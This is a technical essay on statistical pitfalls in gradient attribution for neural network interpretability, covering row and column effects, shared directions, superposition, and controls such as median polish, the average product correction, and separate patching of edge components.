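The standard statistical model for a table like this treats each entry as an overall mean plus a row effect plus a column effect. What is left over is the entry minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. For the link, this gives 7 − 4 − 6.33 + 9.33 = 6.0. For source 1 and target 1, it gives 30 − 20 − 13 + 9.33 = 6.33. Centring the table this way therefore ranks a pair with no link above the pair that has one.

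Centring removes effects that add, but these effects multiply. If every score is aᵢbⱼ, centring leaves

(aᵢ − ā)(bⱼ − b̄),

where ā is the average size and b̄ is the average sensitivity. Even before the link existed, source 1 and target 1 had a remainder of (10 − 4.33)(3 − 2) = 5.67. The largest source will always seem to have a link to the most sensitive target.

Statisticians call this remainder an interaction, which is correct but easy to misread. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines an interaction as non-additive when the function can't be written as a sum of two parts that each ignore one of the inputs. Size times sensitivity can't be written that way, so it is a non-additive interaction even when every source treats all the targets alike.

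The alternative is to divide. If sizes and sensitivities explain everything, the expected score is

row total × column total / grand total.

The expected score for the link is 12 × 19 / 84 = 2.71, and the actual score is 2.58 times as large. For source 1 and target 1, the expected score is 27.86, and the actual score is only 1.08 times as large.

| Pair | Raw score | After centring | Ratio to expected |
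|---|---|---|---|
| Source 3, target 3 (the link) | 7 | 6.00 | 2.58 |
| Source 1, target 1 | 30 | 6.33 | 1.08 |
| Source 1, target 3 | 10 | −7.00 | 0.74 |
| Source 2, target 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.08 |

The ratio reveals the link but understates its strength, because the link's large score raises its row and column totals, which raises the expected score. The actual score is 7 times what size and sensitivity alone would give. Medians are less sensitive than totals to a single large entry. Dividing each row by its median, then each column by its median, and repeating until nothing changes gives exactly 7 for the link and 1 everywhere else. This is a version of John Tukey's median polish that divides instead of subtracting.

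Division gives misleading results when row and column effects add, so the control has to match the way the effects combine. Suppose two sources have row effects of 10 and 1, two targets have column effects of 10 and 1, and each score is the sum of its row and column effects. The rows of scores are then (20, 11) and (11, 2). Centring correctly leaves zero everywhere. Dividing each score by the value expected from its row and column totals gives ratios of 0.92 and 1.20 in the first row and 1.20 and 0.52 in the second, and the two ratios of 1.20 suggest links that don't exist.

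The dot product in gradient attributions is a good reason to expect row and column effects to multiply. A researcher can check this by centring the table and comparing the remainders with the products of the row and column effects. If the remainders grow in proportion to those products, the effects multiply. Tukey's test of additivity is a formal version of this check. If the scores are positive, taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so centring works on the logarithms.

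A tiny score can still have a large ratio to its expected value. For example, a score of 0.01 has a ratio of 10 if the expected value is 0.001, but it may not matter at all. It is therefore sensible to report the raw score next to the ratio.

### Signed scores

Signed scores can cancel in the totals, and the ratio then stops making sense. The toy table has row totals of 3 and −1, column totals of 6 and −4, and a grand total of 2. The formula gives B an expected score of (−1)(−4)/2 = +2 at D, although B only lowers the metric. If the grand total is close to zero, the expected scores become very large.

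Taking absolute values first avoids this. The toy table becomes (6, 3) and (0, 1), and B's ratio at D is 2.5, the highest in the table. This is reasonable even though the score is small, because D is the only target B affects. The ratio no longer shows whether an effect is positive or negative, so the researcher needs to record the signs separately.

The scores also depend on when the researcher takes the absolute value. To capture total influence regardless of sign, Bushnaq and colleagues compute a second version of their dataset-wide scores in which the backward pass starts from the absolute value of the target's activation. This prevents cancellation when the target's activation is positive on some texts and negative on others. But a source's contributions still cancel if it raises a positive activation on one text and lowers it on another. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Kramár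 and colleagues do, would prevent this too.

Another option is to fit the product directly by choosing signed values of aᵢ and bⱼ that bring aᵢbⱼ as close as possible to the scores. A good fit may also indicate a shared direction, which the next section discusses.

### The same problem in protein research

Biologists have dealt with row and column effects for years when predicting which positions in a protein touch once it folds. They compare the protein's sequence across many species, since two positions that tend to change together may touch. The results go in a table whose rows and columns are both positions in the protein, and each entry measures how strongly two positions are coupled. *Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction* (Vorberg, Seemayer and Söding, 2018) shows a typical table, in which positions that score highly with almost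 all others form clear horizontal and vertical stripes.

The usual remedy is the average product correction, which Dunn and colleagues proposed in 2008. *Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* gives the formula:

corrected score = score − (row mean × column mean) / overall mean.

The subtracted term equals the expected score in the ratio method. In the worked table, the correction leaves 4.3 for the link and 2.1 for source 1 and target 1, so it also finds the link.

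Vorberg and colleagues also explain why the background takes the form of a product. They show that if two positions have no coupling, their expected score is roughly proportional to the product of the square roots of their entropies, where entropy measures how much a position varies across species. The score sums the squared coefficients for every pair of amino acids. Estimation errors make these squares positive even when the true coefficients are zero, and more variable positions have more of these errors. A correction that uses only the entropies removed nearly as much noise as the average product correction. Absolute attribution scores could have a similar problem, since random error makes the average absolute value positive even when the true effect is zero.

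These effects also appear in neural networks, even without gradients. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) studies language models trained on protein sequences. One established method replaces the amino acid at each position with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. The entries in the resulting matrix come from real interventions, so they contain no approximation error. The method still applies the average product correction, because the row and column background "otherwise swamps the true contact signal".

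Protein researchers can check a correction against known three-dimensional structures, whereas the true connections in a language model are usually unknown. Working on proteins, Vorberg and colleagues repeatedly found that a change to their model improved results before the average product correction but worsened them after it. An attribution method that looks better on raw scores may therefore have no advantage once researchers account for row and column effects.

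### Components that act like a bias

Bushnaq and colleagues found a large row effect in an example where the model has to close an angle bracket. Their attribution graph kept three subcomponents from the output matrix of the last attention layer. Ablating two of them only lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.498, but ablating the third as well almost destroyed the prediction. The third has very high attributions to many later targets. They call it a "bias" subcomponent, after the constant that many network layers add to their output regardless of the input. They think it matters mainly because it sets the typical size of later activations.

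The high scores show that the subcomponent matters, but none of them shows that it passes information about brackets to a particular target. Bushnaq and colleagues' scaling doesn't remove this kind of row effect, because a source that writes more strongly whenever it is active still gets higher scores.

A component that is always on can have a large score everywhere if the score uses the activation itself, as this one does. Attribution patching instead uses the change in activation between two prompts. This removes the row effect of a source whose output is the same on both prompts, but not the row effect of a source whose output changes a lot between them.

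Bushnaq and colleagues' table of nonlinear interactions inside an MLP also has visible stripes, which come from a few subcomponents that seem to interact with nearly all the others. Its entries are a rough measure of interaction, not gradient attributions. An entry is high if two subcomponents have large weights to the same neurons and are active on the same tokens.

Some of these stripes may only reflect differences in size, because the measure divides each row by the subcomponent's overlap with itself. Suppose two subcomponents are always active and have identical weights, but one has an activation of 10 and the other 1. Their overlap is 10, so the entry in the weaker one's row is 10/1 = 10 and the entry in the stronger one's row is 10/100 = 0.1. A strong subcomponent thus creates a vertical stripe, and a weak one that overlaps with many strong ones creates a horizontal stripe.

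Chen, Plaat and van Stein (*Every Component Is a Lookup*, 2026) found components in GPT-2 small that behave like a bias. Their method uses no gradients. It holds the attention weights and neuron activations at their values on the prompt and passes credit backwards from the answer. On the John and Mary task, they recorded which components received credit for feeding known parts of the circuit, then repeated the analysis on prompts in which no name repeats. Circuit components in layers 2 to 6 received credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the new prompts, while components in layer 0 received it about as often on both. The layer-0 scores are therefore not evidence that those components deal with repeated names.

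The rankings also gave evidence of a specific connection. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the attention heads that feed the name movers' queries and appeared every time, as expected from the known circuit. Among the heads that feed the name movers' keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared 48 per cent of the time. If the S-inhibition heads had large scores everywhere, they should have ranked highly in both lists. However, the queries come from the final position and the keys come from all positions in the prompt, so part of the difference could be that the S-inhibition heads write more strongly at the final position.

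Large activations don't always mean that a component matters. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) ranks rows of MLP weights in one layer of the language model SmolLM2-1.7B by activation ratio, to find rows with unusually high gain. Ablating the second-ranked row raised the model's loss by only 2.2 per cent, and the increase was 130 times as large when the fourth-ranked row was ablated.

### Gradient size by layer

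Gradients can also be larger in some layers than in others, which affects every component in those layers. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers from ten random seeds to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 20 components, with four heads and an MLP in each of four layers. Ye ranked the components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when they were ablated, on lists longer than those used in training. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, where individual seeds ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

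In these experiments, Ye measured the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, which is commonly used to decide which parts of a network to remove. Ye did not multiply this gradient by an activation or a change in activation, so it is not a gradient attribution as the other papers use the term. The low correlation for sorting therefore doesn't show that attribution patching would have done badly.

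Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if its gradient rank is at least six places too high, and a Hidden Hero if it is at least six places too low. For sorting, the heads divided clearly by layer:

| Layer | Average gradient size | Overvalued heads (of 40) | Undervalued heads (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

A difference in gradient scale between layers could produce this pattern by itself. Heads in layer 3 have small gradients, so they tend to fall near the bottom of the gradient ranking, where a head is much more likely to be ranked too low than too high. For example, suppose two early heads have true effects of 1 and 3, and two late heads have true effects of 2 and 4. If early gradients are ten times as large, the gradient scores are 10, 30, 2 and 4. The rank correlation across all four heads is zero,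 even though the scores order the heads perfectly within each layer. Ye doesn't report correlations within layers, so it's unclear whether the gradient scores ranked heads poorly within each layer or were only on different scales across layers.

Ye notes the effect of layer position but also proposes a second cause, that the overvalued heads are redundant and compensate for one another. On the sorting task, ablating one of these heads lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual ablations.

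The figure of 14 is too high because it is the joint drop divided by the average single drop rather than by the sum of the single drops. If the joint ablation removed two heads, the sum would be about 6 points and the ratio about 7. The table above has 35 overvalued heads across ten seeds, or 3.5 per seed, which would give a sum of about 11 points and a ratio of 4. The seeds also differ a lot. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, less than the sum for even two heads. In another, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73 per cent to zero. So these heads seem to compensate for one another in most seeds, but less than Ye claims.

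Redundancy also doesn't explain why the overvalued heads have large gradients. In the earlier example of a head that attends to two positions with the same information, redundancy made the gradient almost zero. Ye's results for individual seeds allow a partial test. If redundancy causes the mismatch, seeds with larger joint drops should have lower correlations between gradient size and ablation effect, and they do, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. But ten seeds are too few to rule out chance, and a seed with a worse mismatch will usually have more overvalued heads to remove, which would also increase the joint drop. A better test would compare the joint drop from removing the overvalued heads with the drop from removing the same number of other heads from the same layers.

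Heads with a high gradient and a small individual effect can still be important. On the sorting task, Ye found that ablating the top two overvalued components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, while ablating the top two undervalued components lowered it by 13.9.

### Tables with prompts as rows

A table can also have prompts as its rows and components as its columns. If one prompt has unusually large gradients, all the scores in its row will be large. Components' scores can therefore rise and fall together across prompts even if the components don't work together.

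| Prompt | A | B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The original scores of A and B have a correlation of zero. Multiplying all the gradients on prompt 4 by ten raises it to 0.996, although nothing connects the two components. Using ranks instead of values reduces the correlation only to 0.5.

The choice of metric can cause such differences. If the metric is the log probability of the correct token, its slope with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the token. The slope is 0.01 on a prompt where p is 0.99 and 0.5 on one where p is 0.5, so the second prompt can have gradients 50 times as large. The logit difference doesn't have this problem, but layer normalisation can still make gradients larger on some prompts than on others.

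Dividing every score by its prompt's total, to correct for differences in scale between prompts, biases the correlation between two components toward negative values. The resulting shares add up to 1, so if there are only two components, one share falls whenever the other rises and the correlation is −1. The bias is much smaller with hundreds of components. The researcher can avoid it by calculating each prompt's scale from components other than the two being compared.

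A standard significance test can miss the problem too. It shuffles one component's scores across prompts many times and checks how often a correlation as strong as the real one appears. Shuffling breaks any link between the components, but it also separates the scores from the scale of their prompts, so almost any pair can look significant. Removing the prompt scale before shuffling, or shuffling only among prompts of similar scale, can prevent this.

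### Controls for real tables

The simplest control is to divide each score by its row total. In the worked table, the link makes up 58 per cent of source 3's total, just above the 50 per cent that sources 1 and 2 each have at target 1. But this control doesn't remove column effects. If the link's score were 4 instead of 7, its share would fall to 44 per cent, below the shares that sources 1 and 2 have at target 1. The ratio method would still detect the link, because a score of 4 is four times what size and sensitivity alone would give.

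In real transformers, a component can feed only later components. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 0 can feed 132 heads in later layers, while a head in layer 10 can feed only 12. Row totals therefore depend partly on how many targets a source has, but the formula for the expected score assumes that every pair is possible. Dividing by medians still works if the researcher leaves out the impossible pairs.

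Chen and colleagues tested their scores on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, they took five components from nearly every layer. They removed each component's output from the input to all later attention blocks, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They compared components within the same layer to control for differences between layers. Scores in the largest model span four to five orders of magnitude, so a method could do well overall just by ranking the layers correctly. Within layers, the average rank correlation between a component's score and the damage from removing its output was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

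These are strong results, but Chen and colleagues chose components whose scores were spread across the range, which makes them easier to rank than a random sample. More importantly, each score is a sum over all later attention blocks or all later MLPs, and each ablation covered the same group. The experiment therefore shows that the method predicts row totals well, but doesn't test whether it can identify which particular target a component feeds.

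A size-matched comparison tests whether a high score is specific to the pair. The researcher keeps the target fixed and replaces the source with random components of similar size from the same layer. If most of them score as highly at that target, the original score isn't evidence of a specific link. In the worked table, source 3 scores 7 at target 3, while source 2, the closest to it in size, scores 2. The method works less well for the largest components, which warrant the most suspicion, because they often have no match. No other source in the worked table is close to source 1 in size, and a model may contain only a few components like the bias subcomponent.

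Researchers can also compare a table with random tables that have the same row and column totals. For the worked table, they can treat the grand total of 84 as 84 units, each with a row label and a column label, and shuffle only the column labels. The link's entry reaches 7 or more in about 0.4 per cent of these shuffles, while the entry for source 1 and target 1 reaches 30 or more in about 21 per cent. Shuffling all the entries freely wouldn't preserve the totals, so every score of a large source would look surprising.

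Attribution scores have no natural unit, so the result of this kind of shuffle depends on the unit chosen. If the researcher writes the same scores in tenths, the table has 840 units and the 21 per cent falls to roughly 0.1 per cent, which makes the same unremarkable entry look highly significant. The shuffle is therefore better for true counts, such as the number of prompts on which each edge passes a cut-off. If the table only records which edges a circuit contains, the researcher can swap edges in pairs, replacing A→C and B→D with A→D and B→C, which preserves the number of edges at every source and target. For the scores themselves, variation across repeated samples of prompts is a better guide to noise.

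### When a row effect is the mechanism

One objection to all these controls is that a row effect can be what the researcher is looking for. A component might send the same information to many others, and this could be an important part of how the model works. The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to do this. Its ratios could be close to 1 at every target, even though circuits often need it. Corrected scores are therefore a poor way to choose the edges of a circuit, but they are useful for deciding whether a source has a special connection to one target.

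A claim that a component broadcasts needs evidence about many targets. A researcher could patch the component's output into each target separately and check that many of them respond, and that they respond more than they do to other components of similar size. Showing only the edge with the largest score would be misleading, because the connection would look specific to that pair.

The researcher should also test whether the component broadcasts information or only a constant, by replacing its activation with the average over many texts. This removes the information but keeps the constant. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the bias subcomponent completely, so the damage could have come from losing either. If the model still closed the bracket with the average, the subcomponent would be setting the scale of later activations, as they suspect. If it failed, the subcomponent would also be carrying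 information that depends on the text.

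## Large attributions that come from a direction many components share

When many components write to and respond to the same direction, that direction adds a term to the score of every pair.

Let u be a vector of length 1 along the shared direction. Split the change in source i's output, xᵢ, into a part along u and a remainder, and split the gradient at target j's input, gⱼ, in the same way:

xᵢ = aᵢu + rᵢ

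gⱼ = bⱼu + sⱼ

Both remainders are perpendicular to u, so the cross terms in the dot product are zero and the score is

xᵢ · gⱼ = aᵢbⱼ + rᵢ · sⱼ.

Suppose a and b are 10 for every component and all the remainders have length 3. The shared term is then 100 for every pair, and the specific term lies between −9 and 9, so every pair scores between 91 and 109, depending on how well its remainders match. In a stream with 768 dimensions, unrelated remainders would be almost perpendicular, so nearly all pairs would score between 99 and 101.

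A table of products aᵢbⱼ has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same row. When the shared term dominates, the attribution table is close to rank one, and every source seems linked to every target. Dividing each score by the lengths of the two vectors doesn't help, because each vector has length √109 and two components with nothing else in common still have a cosine of 100/109, or about 0.92.

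The ratio control for row and column effects removes a single shared direction, because the shared term is the product of a source term and a target term, but it fails when there are two shared directions. Suppose sources 1 and 2 write to one direction, which targets 1 and 2 respond to, and sources 3 and 4 write to another, which targets 3 and 4 respond to. Eight of the 16 pairs score 100 and the rest score 0. Every row and column total is 200, so the expected score for each pair is 200 × 200 / 800 = 50. The eight pairs therefore each have a ratio of 100 / 50 = 2, although no source is specific to one target.

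### Mean activations and position

The average activation is one source of shared directions. As with the bias subcomponent, a score based on the activation itself can mostly measure a constant.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows how arbitrary such a score can be. It compared two handwritten-digit classifiers that give identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same values shifted down by 1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both gave different attributions for the two networks. For example, f(x) = 2x at x = 0.5 has the same output and slope as g(x) = 2x + 2 at x = −0.5, but gradient times input gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gave matching attributions when the baseline was a black image for both networks, because the shift cancels when the baseline is subtracted from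 the input. Such a shift also cancels in attribution patching.

Many components also share directions that encode position in the text. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used a method described below to rewrite the activations of GPT-2 small in new directions. In the middle of the model, position in the sequence explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the first four directions. The first direction marked the first token, and the activation along the second rose steadily through the sequence. Both directions connected strongly to most of the attention block's outputs.

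Layer normalisation spreads the effect further because it divides every direction by a quantity that depends on all of them. In GPT-2, the first token has an unusually large activation, so the direction that marks it influences this divisor more than any other direction does. Comparing two prompts of the same length removes most of this background because they have the same positions, but comparing prompts of different lengths may not.

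### Directions common to every output

The metric can also introduce a shared direction. The model applies a softmax to its logits to get probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies each logit's exponential and the sum of those exponentials by the same factor.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input, h(x), to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇h(x) but leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged. Since h can be any function, the change to the logit gradients can be anything.

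For example, suppose a model's stream has two numbers, the logit of "Mary" and the logit of "John". The gradients of the two logits are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second model adds ten times the sum of both numbers to each logit, so its gradients are (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are almost parallel. A component that writes (1, 1) scores 1 on either logit in the first model and 21 in the second, although it has no effect on the probabilities in either. The logit difference has the gradient (1, −1) in both models, so this component correctly scores zero on it.

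*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a full-sized image classifier that was deliberately altered. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner, whatever the image showed. The alteration didn't change heatmaps computed from the probabilities. This doesn't show that ordinary training has such a large effect, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly penalize a large common part in the logits.

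Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest that the gradients of single logits look sensible in ordinary classifiers because the logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments on small images, the gradients became more useful as explanations when training improved this implicit model and less useful when training worsened it. The gradient of one logit may therefore partly reflect how typical the input is, rather than what separates one answer from another.

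The logit difference is a simple remedy because it cancels any shift common to all logits. The log probability does too, although the size of its gradients varies with the model's confidence. Neither metric removes a shared direction that raises the logit for Mary relative to the logit for John. If ten heads write to that direction, all ten will receive large attributions under either metric.

### Gradients that span few dimensions

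A table can contain shared directions even if no single one dominates. The table is the matrix product XGᵀ, where X holds the sources' changes and G the targets' gradients, so its rank can't exceed the rank of either. If the gradients of 500 targets span only three dimensions, each source's row of 500 scores is a weighted sum of the same three patterns, so it contains only three independent facts about the source, however many of the scores are high.

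Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that trained networks tend to have this kind of redundancy. They describe linear dependence among a layer's activations, and among the gradients passed back to it, as two ways that different weights can produce the same function. Exact dependence is unrealistic, so in practice one counts the directions that have more than a negligible effect. They suggest that removing the unused directions would leave a description with fewer interactions.

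The Local Interaction Basis is a practical version of this proposal. It works backwards from the last layer:

1. Find the principal components of a layer's activations (the perpendicular directions along which they vary most), drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Compute the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these directions over a dataset.
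3. Rotate to the directions that best summarise those gradients, drop the ones the next layer doesn't respond to, and scale the rest by how strongly it does.

The method then scores each connection with integrated gradients. If 100 sources and 100 targets share one direction, the new description can replace their 10,000 high-scoring pairs with a single shared component.

This worked fairly well on small models. In networks trained to classify images, the method isolated a direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. Connections were sparser than with principal components alone in every image network and layer tested, and one network kept nearly all its accuracy with 25 connections between each pair of layers. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the sparsity results depended on the layer and the random seed.

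Results on language models were weak. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, but they could do the same with plain principal components. Apart from the position features, the directions were not easy to interpret, and the connections across attention and MLP layers remained dense. The researchers suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than there are dimensions, while language models may represent many more.

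### Features packed into too few dimensions

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. By a standard result called the Welch bound, the average squared dot product between N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

For 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions this is 0.0037, so the typical dot product is at least 0.06 in size. A source therefore affects many targets slightly, whether or not those effects serve a function in the model. Each pair overlaps differently, so there is no single direction u to remove here.

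Turner, Wu and Batson studied such overlaps at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and used a transcoder to describe its MLP. They then calculated the virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The model has 2.9 million parameters, while the expanded description has about 331 million virtual weights.

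They define interference weights as linear interactions between interpretable components, through the low-dimensional stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find them, they measure two things:

- Effectiveness is how much a virtual weight changes the model's predictions. It estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight.
- Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when they remove the weight. A positive value means that the weight improves the predictions.

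Effectiveness is ½ E[Varₚ(a)], where a lists the weight's attributions to all the logits, Varₚ is their variance under the token probabilities p, and E is the average over text. Adding a constant to every attribution doesn't change the variance, so effectiveness, like a logit difference, isn't affected by a contribution that is the same for every logit.

For a weight w that acts on only one logit, the formula becomes ½w² E[s²p(1 − p)], where s is the source's activation and p is now the probability of that logit's token. If s is always 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no influence if it favours a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

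In the clearest example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing this weight would improve the loss slightly, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" to second place.

The size of a virtual weight was generally an unreliable guide. Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size, although the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07.

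The model remained complex after interference was removed, however. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent helped on average. Keeping 90 per cent of the sample's total helpfulness would take only 2.4 per cent of the weights, but across the whole model that is more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues think a better choice of components is needed. Their evidence comes from a single tiny model, and measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of computation even there.

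Attributions for a particular prompt avoid some interference, because an inactive source gets no score. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" still interferes whenever "IN" appears. If the metric is the logit of "utions", the weight gets a high score, and ablating it confirms that it raises that logit. The causal effect is real, but the weight is not part of how the model predicts text. Measuring the effect on the loss reveals this, while a more accurate gradient or a real patch would not.

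An opposite effect through another path can also offset a large attribution. One feature in the same model is active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from token positions. Attention also carries position information to this feature, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Someone who looked only at the direct inputs would conclude that the feature detects position.

### Backward rules that create a shared direction

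Some attribution methods produce a nearly rank-one table even when the model's gradients are varied. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studies methods that replace the ordinary gradient with modified rules for passing credit backwards. One common rule keeps only positive contributions, so the backward pass multiplies a series of matrices with no negative entries.

They prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. The reason is geometric. Multiplying by a matrix without negative entries mixes its columns together in positive amounts, so the possible results lie in a cone that narrows with each layer. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and start from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular:

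| Layers | First vector | Second vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

If the first row were (2, −1) instead, the two vectors would stay perpendicular at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on real image classifiers by passing random vectors backwards from the last layer and measuring the cosine between the results. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine ended at 0.99 or above. With one such method, the explanations for why an image showed a cat and why it showed a dog were almost identical. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative credit affect each other, was the only modified method to pass their tests. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes an explanation that also covers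 guided backpropagation and RectGrad, to which the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply.

In the notation above, these rules shrink the remainders sⱼ until every gⱼ points along u. Subtracting one class's explanation from another's can make the result look more specific, but Sixt and colleagues found that these contrastive versions don't fix the underlying problem. The two explanations are nearly identical, and their difference can't recover information that the backward pass has already lost.

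The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary gradients or integrated gradients. It also doesn't follow from the changes that GIM and relevance patching make, such as halving a product or holding a scaling factor constant, since these don't remove negative entries. The test with random vectors takes only a few backward passes, so anyone who proposes a new backward rule can run it.

### Removing the shared direction

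Once a researcher has identified a shared direction, the simplest control is to subtract its contribution:

corrected score = xᵢ · gⱼ − (xᵢ · u)(gⱼ · u).

This leaves rᵢ · sⱼ. For example, two sources might write (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), and two targets might have these same two vectors as their gradients. The shared direction is the first coordinate.

| Pair | Raw score | Ratio to expected | Without u |
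|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1, target 1 | 109 | 1.04 | 9 |
| Source 1, target 2 | 100 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Source 2, target 1 | 100 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Source 2, target 2 | 109 | 1.04 | 9 |

The two specific links barely show in the ratios, because the shared term makes up most of both the actual and the expected score. Removing u makes them visible, although the specific part is only 9 of the 109.

The difficulty is choosing u. It could be the sources' average output, their first principal component, or the direction that best fits the table as a product. Every table has a best-fitting product, even one made of random noise, and in some tables it is just one strong link. The researcher should therefore check that many components use the direction. One measure of how many is

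(Σaᵢ²)² / Σaᵢ⁴.

Ten sources with a = 10 give 10. One source with a = 10 and nine with a = 1 give about 1.2, so removing that direction would mostly delete one source's contribution. The same check applies to the targets. Estimating u on separate prompts also makes the researcher less likely to remove a chance pattern.

Deleting u from the model's activations and recomputing the gradients is a different experiment, because the deletion can change every later computation. Suppose the stream is (10, 1), where the first number is the shared coordinate and the second is the specific part. If the model divides the stream by its length, the second number becomes about 0.1. If the researcher first sets the shared coordinate to zero, the second number becomes 1, about ten times as large. Replacing the shared coordinate with its average over many texts avoids most of this distortion.

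Random vectors give another baseline, but they must resemble the model's real activations. In the example with a = b = 10, each vector has length √109. A random vector of that length in 768 dimensions would typically have a score of about 4 in absolute value at a target, so a score of 100 looks very large. But this baseline is too easy to beat, because real activations aren't spread evenly over all directions.

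A fairer method draws random vectors whose average size in each direction, and whose correlations between directions, match those of real sources. Most of their length is then along u, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 100. Almost a third of them would score at least 100 in absolute value, so the original score is unremarkable. This method requires matching the average of xxᵀ without first subtracting the mean of x, because if all the sources write to u by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes u from the comparison.

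Patching the two parts of an edge separately gives the most direct evidence. In the example, the estimated effect of patching from source 1 into target 1 is 100 for the part along u alone and 9 for the remainder alone. Another patch keeps the part along u and swaps source 1's remainder for source 2's. The effect at target 1 should fall from 109 to 100, and the effect at target 2 should rise from 100 to 109. Swapping the remainder keeps the input closer to what the model normally receives than deleting a part would.

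### When patching a direction misleads

Patching part of an activation can create an effect that patching all of it doesn't have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher takes the activation on prompt B and changes only its coordinate along v to match prompt A:

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

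where p_A and p_B are the coordinates along v on the two prompts.

The illusion occurs when v combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts but does not affect anything later in the model. The activation along the dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the rest of the model outputs only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so the output is 0 on both, and patching the whole activation from A into B has no effect on it. Patching only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The activation's coordinate along v is 1/√2 on A and −1/√2 on B, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1), and the output rises to 1. Because v includes both numbers, the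 patch uses a difference in the first, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which was 0 on both prompts.

Gradient attribution does not prevent this. The gradient is (0, 1), so the attribution for patching along v is (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, which exactly matches the effect of the patch. The rest of the difference between the prompts is (1, −1), which has an attribution of −1. The two attributions correctly sum to zero, because patching the whole activation has no effect. The same thing could happen when a researcher splits an edge into a part along u and a remainder, so reports should always give the effect of patching the whole edge alongside the effects of the parts.

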